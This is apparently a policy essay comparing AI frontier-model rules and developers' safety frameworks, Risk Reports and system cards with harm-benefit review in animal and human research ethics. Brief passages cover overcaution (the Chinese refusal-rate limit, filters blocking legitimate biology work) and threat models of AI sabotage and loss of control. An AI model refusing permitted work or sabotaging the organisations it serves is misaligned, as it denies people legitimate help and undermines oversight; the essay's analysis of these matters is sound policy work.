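These requirements call for more than a list of test results, but they don't call for an analysis of benefits. A company could mention benefits when it argues that a risk is acceptable, or could ignore them. Two developers could therefore both judge a risk acceptable, one because it thinks the danger is tiny and the other because it thinks a larger danger is worth accepting. The AI Office could question them to learn their reasons. A developer doesn't need the office to approve its report before the model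 goes on sale, but the European Commission can later demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

European privacy law comes closer to requiring a judgement on whether an activity is worthwhile. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to carry out an impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment must cover the risks, the planned safeguards, and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A company that wanted to train a model on patients' messages would have to consider whether it needed all of them. If the risk remains high, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and Levi and colleagues note that regulators may expect this for some frontier models. The authority can prohibit the processing, but its concern is personal data, so this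 review would not cover a model trained without any, even if that model could help someone build a weapon.

### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI largely when a company offers it to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies need to complete this process before a public launch, so filing works much like approval. The measures exempt research and internal use that don't provide a service to the Chinese public.

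A technical standard from 2024 set out what the assessment should contain. It listed 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. Companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

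The second limit is unusual because it measures something users lose when a model is too cautious. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would produce very little forbidden content but would fail the assessment. However, a low rate of needless refusals shows only that the model responds, not that its answers are worth having or justify any particular risk. The authorities don't have to compare the value of the answers with the risk.

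### The texts compared

The table covers duties that apply to frontier developers in general. "None reported" means press or legal accounts of an unpublished draft don't mention such a duty.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Stage covered | Power to block | Harms named | Must the developer analyse benefits? | Must it analyse alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: House bill, under revision | Development, internal use and release | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Mass casualties or major property damage from weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control | No, although a verifier must weigh them for the largest developers | No |
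| Executive order of June 2026: in force | Before wider release | None | Cyberattacks | No | No, although trusted partners get access first |
| Senate draft: no law passed | Design and release | Government, subject to court challenge | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill: not law | Testing, release and use | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Major harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | None reported | None reported |
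| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | Development, release and use | Developer must not proceed if risks are unacceptable; Commission can demand withdrawal | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | No | No |
| California and New York laws: in force; in force from January 2027 | Mainly release, with some reporting on internal use | None | Catastrophic risks similar to those in the FRONTIER Act | No | No |
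| Chinese filing: in force | Before public launch | Authorities can withhold completion of the filing | Prohibited content, discrimination and violations of rights, among others | No, apart from a limit on needless refusals | No |

The last column may matter more than the one before it. Officials can enforce a limit on risk without an estimate of benefits, but a model within that limit may still pose a danger that a restricted release would have avoided. None of these texts requires a developer to state what would be lost by releasing a model only to vetted users, or by waiting three months for a better safeguard.

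### Why practice may differ from the text

An analysis can be done even if no rule requires it. A developer might give a verifier a careful forecast of benefits to support its case, or an evaluator might insist on one out of professional habit. Nobody can tell from reading a statute how often this happens.

Under some of these systems, outsiders might not be able to find out whether reviewers had an analysis of benefits, even after several years. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from the public version of a verifier's report, and these could well include a commercial forecast of who will use a model. The government's version would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The executive order's cyber tests are classified. The lack of a benefit analysis in the public documents therefore wouldn't show that the reviewers never had one.

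Developers can also face more pressure than the formal powers in these frameworks suggest. Participation under the executive order is voluntary, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts. The US government also used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. This happened in the same month that the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and none of the frameworks in the table include export controls.

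## What completed research applications contain

No developer has yet filed a report under the FRONTIER Act, so evidence about what applicants leave out has to come from fields with years of completed applications. Animal research is especially useful because EU law requires a harm-benefit analysis of every project, and in Sweden anyone can request the applications and the committees' decisions. Researchers there have checked these documents against the law.

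### Forty-four Swedish applications

Six regional animal ethics committees decide which animal experiments may go ahead in Sweden. Lawyers chair the committees. Of the other twelve members on each committee, half are researchers and technicians and half are laypeople. Applicants fill in the Swedish Board of Agriculture's online form, which includes a non-technical summary for the public. If information is missing, the committee must ask for it.

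Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Approved Ambiguities*, examined applications that the committees decided in 2020. They excluded requests to alter existing projects, which left 420 new applications, and randomly selected about a tenth of each committee's, 44 in all. They based their scoring guide on the EU directive and the Swedish regulations, and consulted the Board of Agriculture on unclear points. Two researchers independently scored every application, usually marking each item as present, incomplete or absent, then discussed their disagreements. The projects used between 10 and 13,600 animals each. The committees had approved all 44 projects for the maximum of five years.

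Applicants described harm poorly, even by a lenient scoring standard. They could get full marks by briefly mentioning how intense or frequent the harm would be and how long it would last. One applicant did this by writing that the trials were "of relatively short nature" and involved only limited interventions. Only three of the 44 applicants got full marks in the section where applicants weigh harm against benefit, and only one did in the public summary. Almost a third didn't mention harm in the main application, and almost a fifth didn't mention it in the summary.

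One researcher's summary claimed that the animals would suffer no negative effects, although the application listed several invasive procedures and the committee classed the project as severe. *Rethinking 3R strategies* explains that EU authorities must ensure that each summary is accurate and matches the application. This discrepancy should therefore have been caught. Lay committee members may rely on the summary to understand the project.

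Applicants also have to specify humane end-points, the signs of suffering at which staff must relieve an animal's pain or kill it. Only five applicants gave clear criteria for every planned procedure, though nearly all applicants stated the scientific end-point, when researchers would have their answer.

Applicants covered benefits more fully. Most explained what benefit they expected or how large it would be, but only one addressed how likely it was, claiming "high translational value" and "great potential of fulfilling its aims". Several wrote that their project "will" produce a result, which the scorers reasonably did not count as an estimate of likelihood.

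Swedish researchers' later assessments suggest how misleading that "will" can be. Only 59% of those asked believed their project had achieved its goals, and the true share is probably lower, since they were judging their own work.

The applicants' accounts of the 3Rs varied widely. Most described refinement only in part. Of the three, they most often left reduction out of the main application and refinement out of the summary. The scorers gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, accepting "keeping fish in a tub of water whilst they recover" as refinement. But they rejected one applicant's claim that anaesthetising mice before a lethal procedure was a refinement, because nobody may perform that procedure on conscious animals.

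### Where the analyses went missing

Comparing the rules and the form with the applications shows that the gaps had different origins.

| Item | Did the Swedish rules ask for it? | Did the 2020 form ask for it? | What the 44 applicants supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of benefit | No | No | One mentioned it |
| Animals' developmental stage | Yes, if relevant | Age only, if the applicant thought it relevant | More than half gave no information |
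| Intensity, frequency and duration of harm | Not specifically | Not specifically | Three gave enough in their own weighing, one in the summary |
| Housing and care before, during and after the experiment | Yes | Not in this detail | Mostly standard text, which few applicants edited |
| Each of the 3Rs, in the summary | Yes | Yes, by name | 15 confused at least one with another |

Neither the rules nor the form mentioned the likelihood of benefit. Analyzing it is still required, because weighing harm against benefit depends on it, and a European Commission expert group had advised that application forms should invite applicants to address it. The Board of Agriculture writes both the detailed regulations and the form, so it could add the question without waiting for the legislature.

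The directive requires applicants to state and justify the animals' life stages, which can affect how they experience stress and pain. The Swedish form let applicants decide whether age mattered, so a committee might never learn that a researcher had wrongly thought it irrelevant. For housing, the form automatically inserted a description of the applicant's institution. This text was often vague and sometimes unrelated to the species in the experiment. An applicant could submit a section that looked complete without having thought about housing.

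Some of these gaps may have been lawful. The Board reads "relevant" in its regulations as letting committees decide case by case which of 13 listed items they need. Jörgensen and colleagues think this reading may conflict with the directive, which sets a minimum for every application. Their scores therefore depend partly on how they interpret the law, though the Board's reading would not excuse a false statement in a summary.

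Committee members may also have inferred harms that the applicants didn't write down, since someone familiar with an operation can work out much of the harm from a description of it. The scorers made no such inferences, so that they could treat every application alike, and they found no notes in the decisions showing that members had made them. Such inferences would also be less reliable for a new procedure, or for a species that no committee member knew well.

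The sample is small and comes from one country in one year. If one applicant in 44 mentioned likelihood, the share among all 420 could plausibly be as high as about 12%, which is still low. The share of summaries that confused the 3Rs could be between about a fifth and a half.

Scoring applications with a guide based on the law also won't reveal harms that the law overlooks. Rodriguez, Blattner and Martin (2026) argue in *How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy* that harm-benefit analyses give too little consideration to the killing of the animals. If they are right, even an application with full marks can leave out an important harm.

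### How far the form is to blame

Fifteen applicants confused replacement, reduction and refinement, even though the summary section named each term and asked about it. Most mixed up reduction and refinement. The applicants evidently didn't understand the questions, and the documents contain no sign that the committees pointed this out. One applicant confused the terms repeatedly, even in replies to a committee's questions, and the committee approved the project without any written comment on the mistake.

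The form was still partly to blame. The Board supplied no guidance document with it. Applicants had to explain in the main section why animals were necessary, how they had minimised the number used and how staff would reduce suffering, but the section didn't connect these questions with the names of the 3Rs. A short definition beside each box might have prevented some of the confusion.

If a researcher describes pain relief under "reduction", the committee still learns about the pain relief, so a mislabelled answer can be less damaging than a blank one. But the committee doesn't learn whether fewer animals would be enough, and it can easily miss that gap because the box is filled in.

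An earlier pilot study, *Reviewing the Review* (Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues, 2021), also suggests that rewriting the questions would solve only part of the problem. It examined 18 applications from 2017, three from each committee. Swedish rules required applicants to explain how they would observe and assess the animals' pain, but the form had no question about this. Three applicants explained it adequately and nine said nothing. The form also had no question about criteria for humane end-points, yet nine applicants gave clear ones. The summary did ask about the 3Rs, but only nine applicants satisfactorily described replacement, seven reduction and seven refinement.

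Some applicants supplied an analysis without being asked, while others omitted one that the form requested. The numbers are too small to estimate how much a question on the form affects whether applicants supply an analysis. They also can't be used to tell whether applications improved between 2017 and 2020, because the researchers changed their scoring guide between the two studies.

The pilot also covered the committees' written decisions. None of the 18 mentioned any of the 3Rs. Ten addressed harm and benefit only in a stock sentence saying that the committee considered the project's importance to outweigh the animals' suffering, and four mentioned neither. The members may have discussed these matters at length, but a researcher reading the decision would not learn how they had weighed them.

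The Board released a new form in spring 2023. It names all three Rs in the main section and marks which information is required and which is optional. There is still no guidance document, and everyone uses the same form, including researchers who net wild fish and can't know in advance which species they will catch. Jörgensen and colleagues consider the changes they noticed clear improvements, but they did not test the new form, and there appears to be no published evaluation of it. Researchers could evaluate it by scoring a sample of newer applications with the same guide.

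### Questions that Swiss applicants skipped

Swiss authorities also weigh harm against benefit before they license an animal experiment. In *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016) looked for seven precautions against misleading results in 1,277 applications that the authorities had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The precautions included randomisation, which assigns animals to treatments by chance, and blinding, which keeps the person measuring the results from knowing which animals received the treatment. An experiment that lacks such precautions is more likely to exaggerate an effect, so the animals may suffer without anyone learning anything reliable.

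The Swiss form explicitly asked for three of the seven precautions. Of the applicants, 18.5% named a primary outcome (the main result they would measure), 7.9% explained how they had calculated the number of animals, and 2.4% gave a detailed statistical analysis plan. The form did not ask for the other four, but 17.6% of applicants described concealing which treatment the next animal would get, 12.6% described randomisation, 11.4% gave rules for including or excluding animals, and 3.2% mentioned blinding. On average, applicants described the three requested precautions no more often than the other four.

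The scoring was lenient, because an application got credit for any precaution it mentioned for even one experiment. More than half of the applications still mentioned none of the seven.

Applicants answered other parts of the same form much more completely. Vogt and colleagues checked six requested items, including the number of animals, the severity of the procedures and what would happen to the animals at the end. The median application contained 80% of the items that applied to it. The researchers chose these items partly because the official guidance specified what to write, so clearer instructions may explain some of the difference. The items may also be easier to supply than a statistical plan, or officials may have sent applications back when the animal numbers were missing but not when the statistics were.

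The authorities did not enforce all of their own questions. They requested three of the seven precautions, but some applications contained fewer than three.

A researcher can take a precaution without mentioning it, and a survey of Swiss animal researchers by the same group suggests that many do. But the officials could not tell from the application which experiments had these safeguards. They also cannot always rely on the experts who review grant proposals to judge scientific quality, because, as Vogt and colleagues point out, most applications from private companies have had no such review.

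### Animal protocols in other countries

Sweden's problems with public summaries are not unusual in the EU. *European Union Legislation for the Welfare of Animals Used for Scientific Purposes* reports that before 2021 the content of summaries varied considerably, even within one country. Many did not make clear the real impact on the animals, and many explained poorly why the researcher couldn't use an alternative method. The European Commission updated its guidance on summaries in 2022.

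Nobody seems to have published a similar count for animal research in the United States or Canada. Canadian institutions in the Canadian Council on Animal Care's oversight system must send the council written descriptions of their animal work. *Protecting Canada's Lab Animals* (Black, Fenton and Ormandy, 2022) reports that neither these descriptions nor the council's assessment reports are public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Canadian applicants do better than Swedish ones. Even the Swiss study depended on unusual access, under a contract that protected applicants' confidentiality. In *The PLOS Biology XV Collection*, the research ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman praises the Swiss study for offering a glimpse of a process that is almost closed to systematic research.

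American applicants must justify the species and number of animals, explain how they will limit pain, and show that they have followed the 3Rs, according to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*. But *From Mice to Monkeys?* explains that neither the Animal Welfare Act nor the policy for most government-funded research specifically requires committees to do a harm-benefit analysis. An American application could therefore satisfy these rules without estimating the likely benefit. Swedish committees also lacked such an estimate.

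Two long-serving members and chairs of animal committees at the University of Wisconsin–Madison write in *Influence of animal pain and distress on judgments of animal research justifiability* that review would improve if each application quantified the animals' potential harm or distress as far as possible. The United States has not adopted recommendations to do this, and they think the resulting judgements remain largely subjective.

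### Forms for research on people

Review forms for human research seldom ask applicants about harms to communities or society. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* reports that Flicker and colleagues examined forms from 30 review boards in Canada and the United States. Only 13% asked about risks and benefits to a community or to society, and none asked whether the community had helped identify the reasons for the research.

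A Canada-wide study examined 89 forms for projects that researchers carry out with a community, where harm to the community should be an obvious concern. Every form asked about risks to individuals, but only 20% asked about risks and benefits to communities. All but one asked about individual consent, while 25% asked about the community's consent.

A survey of drug use in a small town can protect each participant's name and still damage the reputation of everyone who lives there, including people who refused to take part. Most boards' forms didn't ask about this kind of harm, so an applicant could answer all the questions about participants honestly without mentioning it. A board member might still raise it, so the blank forms can't show how often boards overlooked it. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance* traces the omission to Canada's national research ethics policy, which concentrates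 on individuals, so the forms may reproduce a gap in the policy.

### The animal evidence behind human trials

Before an early trial of a drug on people, the sponsor gives the review board an investigator brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug. Under an international guideline, the brochure should allow a clinician to make an "unbiased risk-benefit assessment" of the trial. The evidence that a new drug might work often comes from experiments on animals, so the board needs to know how reliable those experiments are.

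Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures*, examined 109 brochures for early trials that three German review boards had approved. The brochures included 708 animal studies of whether the drugs worked. Sponsors reported randomisation for 4% of these studies and the number of animals for 26%, but never reported blinding or explained how they had chosen the number of animals. Eighteen brochures contained no such studies.

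The board usually couldn't find the details elsewhere, because sponsors cited no published report for 89% of the studies. For the 80 studies with a reference, Wieschowski and colleagues compared the brochures with the published papers. The papers gave the number of animals for 91% of the studies, but the brochures did so for only 10%. The papers reported randomisation for 28% and the brochures for 1%. In those cases, the sponsor left existing information out of the brochure that the board received.

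The results were also suspiciously good. Ninety percent of the animal studies showed an effect and only 6% showed none, with the direction unclear in the rest. The median group size, where sponsors reported it, was eight animals. With two groups of that size, a drug with a large true effect of one standard deviation would produce a statistically significant result a little less than half the time. The high success rate could be due to much larger effects, biased experiments, or sponsors leaving failures out of the brochure.

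A more innocent explanation is that companies take only the most promising drugs into human trials. Wieschowski and colleagues doubt this explains the pattern, because a good research programme should also include experiments that find where a drug stops working, such as at too low a dose. When failed experiments are missing, a board can overestimate the benefit. *The bench is closer to the bedside than we think* cites an estimate that one in six animal experiments on stroke goes unpublished, which makes treatments look about 30% more effective than they are.

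Of the 109 brochures, 97 came from one university hospital, so they were not a random sample. Almost all also mentioned some evidence from people, so the boards were not relying on animal evidence alone. Still, this is a hard judgement to make with poor information. *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* reports a survey of 148 review board chairs. In it, 91% thought their board did this work very well or excellently, but more than a third did not feel very prepared for key parts of it.

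The international guideline states what the brochure should achieve, but Wieschowski and colleagues knew of no regulatory standard for how sponsors should design and report these animal studies. They recommend a table of the precautions taken in each experiment and a statement of whether the brochure includes all the animal evidence and, if not, how the sponsor chose what to include. If a board learned that it had seen only six of ten experiments, it could ask for the other four.

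## What developers' safety frameworks and system cards contain

AI developers already write documents that resemble a researcher's application to an ethics committee. Safety frameworks are company policies for deciding whether to train, use or release a model, and system cards are published with the models. Unlike the researcher, the company usually writes the rules, supplies the analysis and makes the decision itself.

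Developers tend to describe possible catastrophes at length and say little about how much good a particular model will do, whereas the Swedish applicants covered benefits more fully than harms. Among the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, only Anthropic's clearly requires a written judgement on whether benefits justify risks. Anthropic has made that judgement for the company as a whole, which leaves open whether any one release was worth its risk.

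### Anthropic's written judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that took effect in July. One of its aims is to ensure that the benefits of Anthropic's models to the world exceed their costs. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering the main threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk. The report must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. The policy doesn't specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that they don't.

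Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide on any plans that depend on it. Afterwards they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic must provide a fuller analysis of benefits only when it has concluded that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it defends its decision to go ahead partly on the ground that competitors would create much of that risk anyway. It must then set out the benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, and compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors'. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

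The argument about competitors explains much of Anthropic's current policy. Before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company had committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now reasons that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true of any single company, but if five developers each reason this way, all five go ahead, and none of them has to conclude in its reports that the total risk is worth taking. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

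The Risk Report also comes too late to serve as an application for release, because it covers models already in public use as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a matching analysis of its benefits. Anthropic can therefore comply with the policy without publishing a judgement that a particular model should be released.

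### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with a "High" capability, one that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A "Critical" capability, one that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, requires safeguards during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

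This test does not formally include a model's usefulness, though usefulness could easily influence how much reduction in risk the leaders find sufficient. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's list of harms has changed as well. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the April 2025 version stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later, a separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to consider, and OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices align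 with that code and with California's law. The official list seems to have led OpenAI to include a harm that it had dropped from its voluntary one. Neither the code nor the headings of OpenAI's document include an analysis of benefits.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external release. For some abilities in AI research, it also does so before large-scale internal use. The reviewers have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

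Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, comes closer to comparing benefits and risks. Meta wrote that it considers both when deciding how to develop and deploy advanced AI. It said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk, and would not release a model that would significantly help bring about a catastrophe. Senior managers review the assessment, but Meta didn't promise to give outsiders a written comparison.

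| Framework | Question for the decision-makers | Are benefits weighed? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Do benefits justify the identified risks? | Yes, in writing, in periodic reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Do safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm? | Not in the formal test | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
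| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Not in the formal test | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Does the model stay below the risk limits? | Meta says so, but promises no written comparison | Senior managers |

A framework that caps risk can leave benefits out, but none of these three caps is a number. Outsiders can't tell whether "sufficiently minimized" means a one-in-a-million chance of disaster or a one-in-a-thousand chance, which the company accepts because the model looks valuable.

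### Inside Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It is more than 100 pages long. About four of those pages describe benefits, and the risk-benefit determination is two sentences long.

| Analysis needed for the decision | What the February report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harms | A section on each of four threats, with safeguards and a risk rating | Present |
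| Other harms | A list of topics that Anthropic studies elsewhere | Not part of the weighing |
| Benefits of the company's work | Examples, a few with numbers | Partial |
| Benefits of each model | No separate estimate in the section on benefits | Absent |
| Delayed or restricted release | No comparison in the determination | Absent |
| Uncertainty | Verbal ratings and caveats | Partial |

Anthropic assessed four threats. It rated the risk from automated research that advances technology faster than society can adapt "very low". It rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by an AI system with access to an organisation's computers or decisions, and help with known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from help with new chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each threat, it considered both the risk that its own models add and the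 risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

The reliability of these ratings depends on the evidence behind them. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That is a small sample of people with a stake in the result, though they may have known the model better than anyone. The review also led Anthropic to revise its report. METR (2026) published one review of the version it first received and another that anticipated the revisions.

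Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out child safety, political bias, self-harm, users' delusions, effects on jobs and cyberattacks, which Anthropic lists among the subjects of its other research. It left them out because it expects to develop better safeguards by studying a few threats closely than by spreading its effort over many.

That is a sensible way to plan safety research, but it weakens the report's conclusion that Anthropic's development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits in the report include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. A test that counts everyday help for scientists should also count everyday harm to users. The FRONTIER Act's test has the same imbalance.

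Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit: directing AI towards especially useful work, making safety practices cheap enough for other companies to adopt, and informing the public and policymakers. It says that being among the leading developers helps it provide all three. Readers can check some of its examples, which include research tools that other organisations use and Anthropic's support for California's frontier AI law. But the report doesn't estimate the total benefit or how likely the hoped-for effects are.

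The Swedish applicants also tended to skip the likelihood of benefit. A bigger difference is that an applicant has to defend one project, while Anthropic defends its position as a leading AI company and discusses losing that position as the alternative.

Suppose a company's work as a whole brings 1,000 units of benefit. Releasing its newest model today would cause 50 units of expected harm, while waiting three months for a better safeguard would cut the harm to 20 and lose 10 units of benefit. Releasing today leaves a net benefit of 950 units and waiting leaves 970, so the company should wait. Both choices easily pass the societal test, so a reader who knows only that the company passed can't tell whether it made the better choice.

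Anthropic could reply that a company that always waits may lose customers, then researchers, and finally the influence that the report lists as a benefit. This is a fair reason to include some of that influence in a decision about one model. The relevant amount is the influence that would be lost by delaying that model, which is probably far less than the value of the whole company.

The determination doesn't compare the releases that took place with delayed or restricted release. The policy doesn't list such a comparison among the report's contents, so Anthropic didn't omit a listed item. The closest item in the policy is the fuller benefits analysis, which treats keeping existing models and building more capable ones as separate options. Anthropic considered the risks low in February, so that analysis wasn't required.

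One of the report's main caveats is that Anthropic, by building leading models, may speed up its rivals, some of whom train their own models on Claude's answers. The report describes this effect as hard to quantify and says it qualifies the conclusion that risk is low. Both this possible harm and the benefits come from being at the frontier, yet the report counts the benefits in the company's favour and leaves the harm as a caveat for further study.

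Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the 186-page document again concludes that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits this time include the long delay before wider access to a model called Mythos Preview, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and support for some state laws. Thezvi sees merit in several of these but objects that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the result. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not one of the core threats.

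The August report does estimate the probability of one harm, a new biological weapon far worse than Covid. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given group tries to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. With ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of overall estimates he reports.

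The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, and AI models would account for only part of the danger. thezvi suspects the estimates are too low, especially for accidental release and for attempts by large countries that expect to succeed. Still, readers can now dispute each step of the risk estimates, which they can't do for the benefits because his summary of that section contains no comparable figures.

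The report also disclosed a failure that the February report had missed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The February report, published during this period, listed the filters among the safeguards in place. A developer can answer every question sincerely and still mislead reviewers, so an application needs some independent check that the safeguards are running.

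### System cards, published with each model

Developers publish system cards at release, so the cards are closer in time to the decision than Risk Reports are. Anthropic's latest card covering a full new model family in two versions dates from September 2026. Several earlier cards from that year show how the company reasons about risk, often by comparing a new model with one it has already judged.

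Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and dangerous goals in the model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk of harm from the model's own goals, as very low.

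Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work and is sound if the earlier judgement was correct, but each later card repeats any error in that judgement. Small increases in risk can also add up without any one of them seeming to need a new justification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

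The Opus 5 card reports gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and office work. But many users already had Fable 5, so the benefit of the release is only what Opus 5 adds to that, perhaps through lower cost or greater speed. Test scores don't measure this benefit because they don't show how many people need the extra ability or what they would do without it.

Anthropic restricts some releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. A company choosing between such forms has to make some judgement about what biologists lose when a filter blocks legitimate work and how much danger the filter prevents.

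A developer may weigh harms and benefits separately for each customer. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would consider whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial before relaxing safeguards for that partner. A summary of those decisions would help a reviewer compare a general release with a restricted one.

Cards are also hard to compare over time because developers can change what they measure, whereas researchers applying to experiment on animals in the EU can't redefine "severe". In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that significantly help dangerous groups to models that can substitute for the scarce experts such groups would otherwise need. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and complains that the system card called the change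 a clarification. Anthropic's record of changes calls it a revision, made to track the real threat more closely. Even if the new definition is better, a model that falls below it might have crossed the old one.

### Studies that score the documents

The most detailed study of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from late 2025, its researchers scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

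The total scores are less informative about how companies weigh harm against benefit, because all four of the study's main categories concern risk. A company could raise its score considerably without saying more about benefits or narrower releases.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, looks at disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the set of companies. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. A reviewer would need information about use and effects to estimate benefits and to notice everyday harms.

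IBM scored 95 for openness, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A commercial company can evidently disclose a great deal, though IBM has less to lose by disclosing because it isn't competing to build the most capable model. A high score also doesn't show that a company's decisions are good.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave eight developers letter grades based on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. The highest overall grade was a C+. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI and chose the indicators, though outside experts assigned the grades. A sceptic can reject the grades and still accept the underlying facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

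STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, sets out what a model report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including how the test worked, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how human experts performed. With those details, an outsider can judge whether a low score means that the model is safe or that the test was poor. No similar standard seems to be in common use for claims about benefits.

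### Developers' reasons for leaving things out

Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to protect safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to comply with the law. Safety is a strong reason to remove some details, since a precise account of a filter's weaknesses would help people get around it. This reason applies much less to benefits, because an estimate of how many hospitals will use a model is of little help to an attacker.

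Such an estimate might still reveal the company's business plans. A developer could publish a range, or give the exact forecast only to reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic already has a procedure for this, in which outside reviewers receive reports with very few redactions, then publish their opinion of the analysis and the redactions.

A full outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing the company's conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, but according to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the August report. Reviewers must address topics including the strength of the report's reasoning and ways to reduce risk. The required topics don't specifically include whether the claimed benefits are real, so a reviewer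 would have to raise that when assessing the reasoning.

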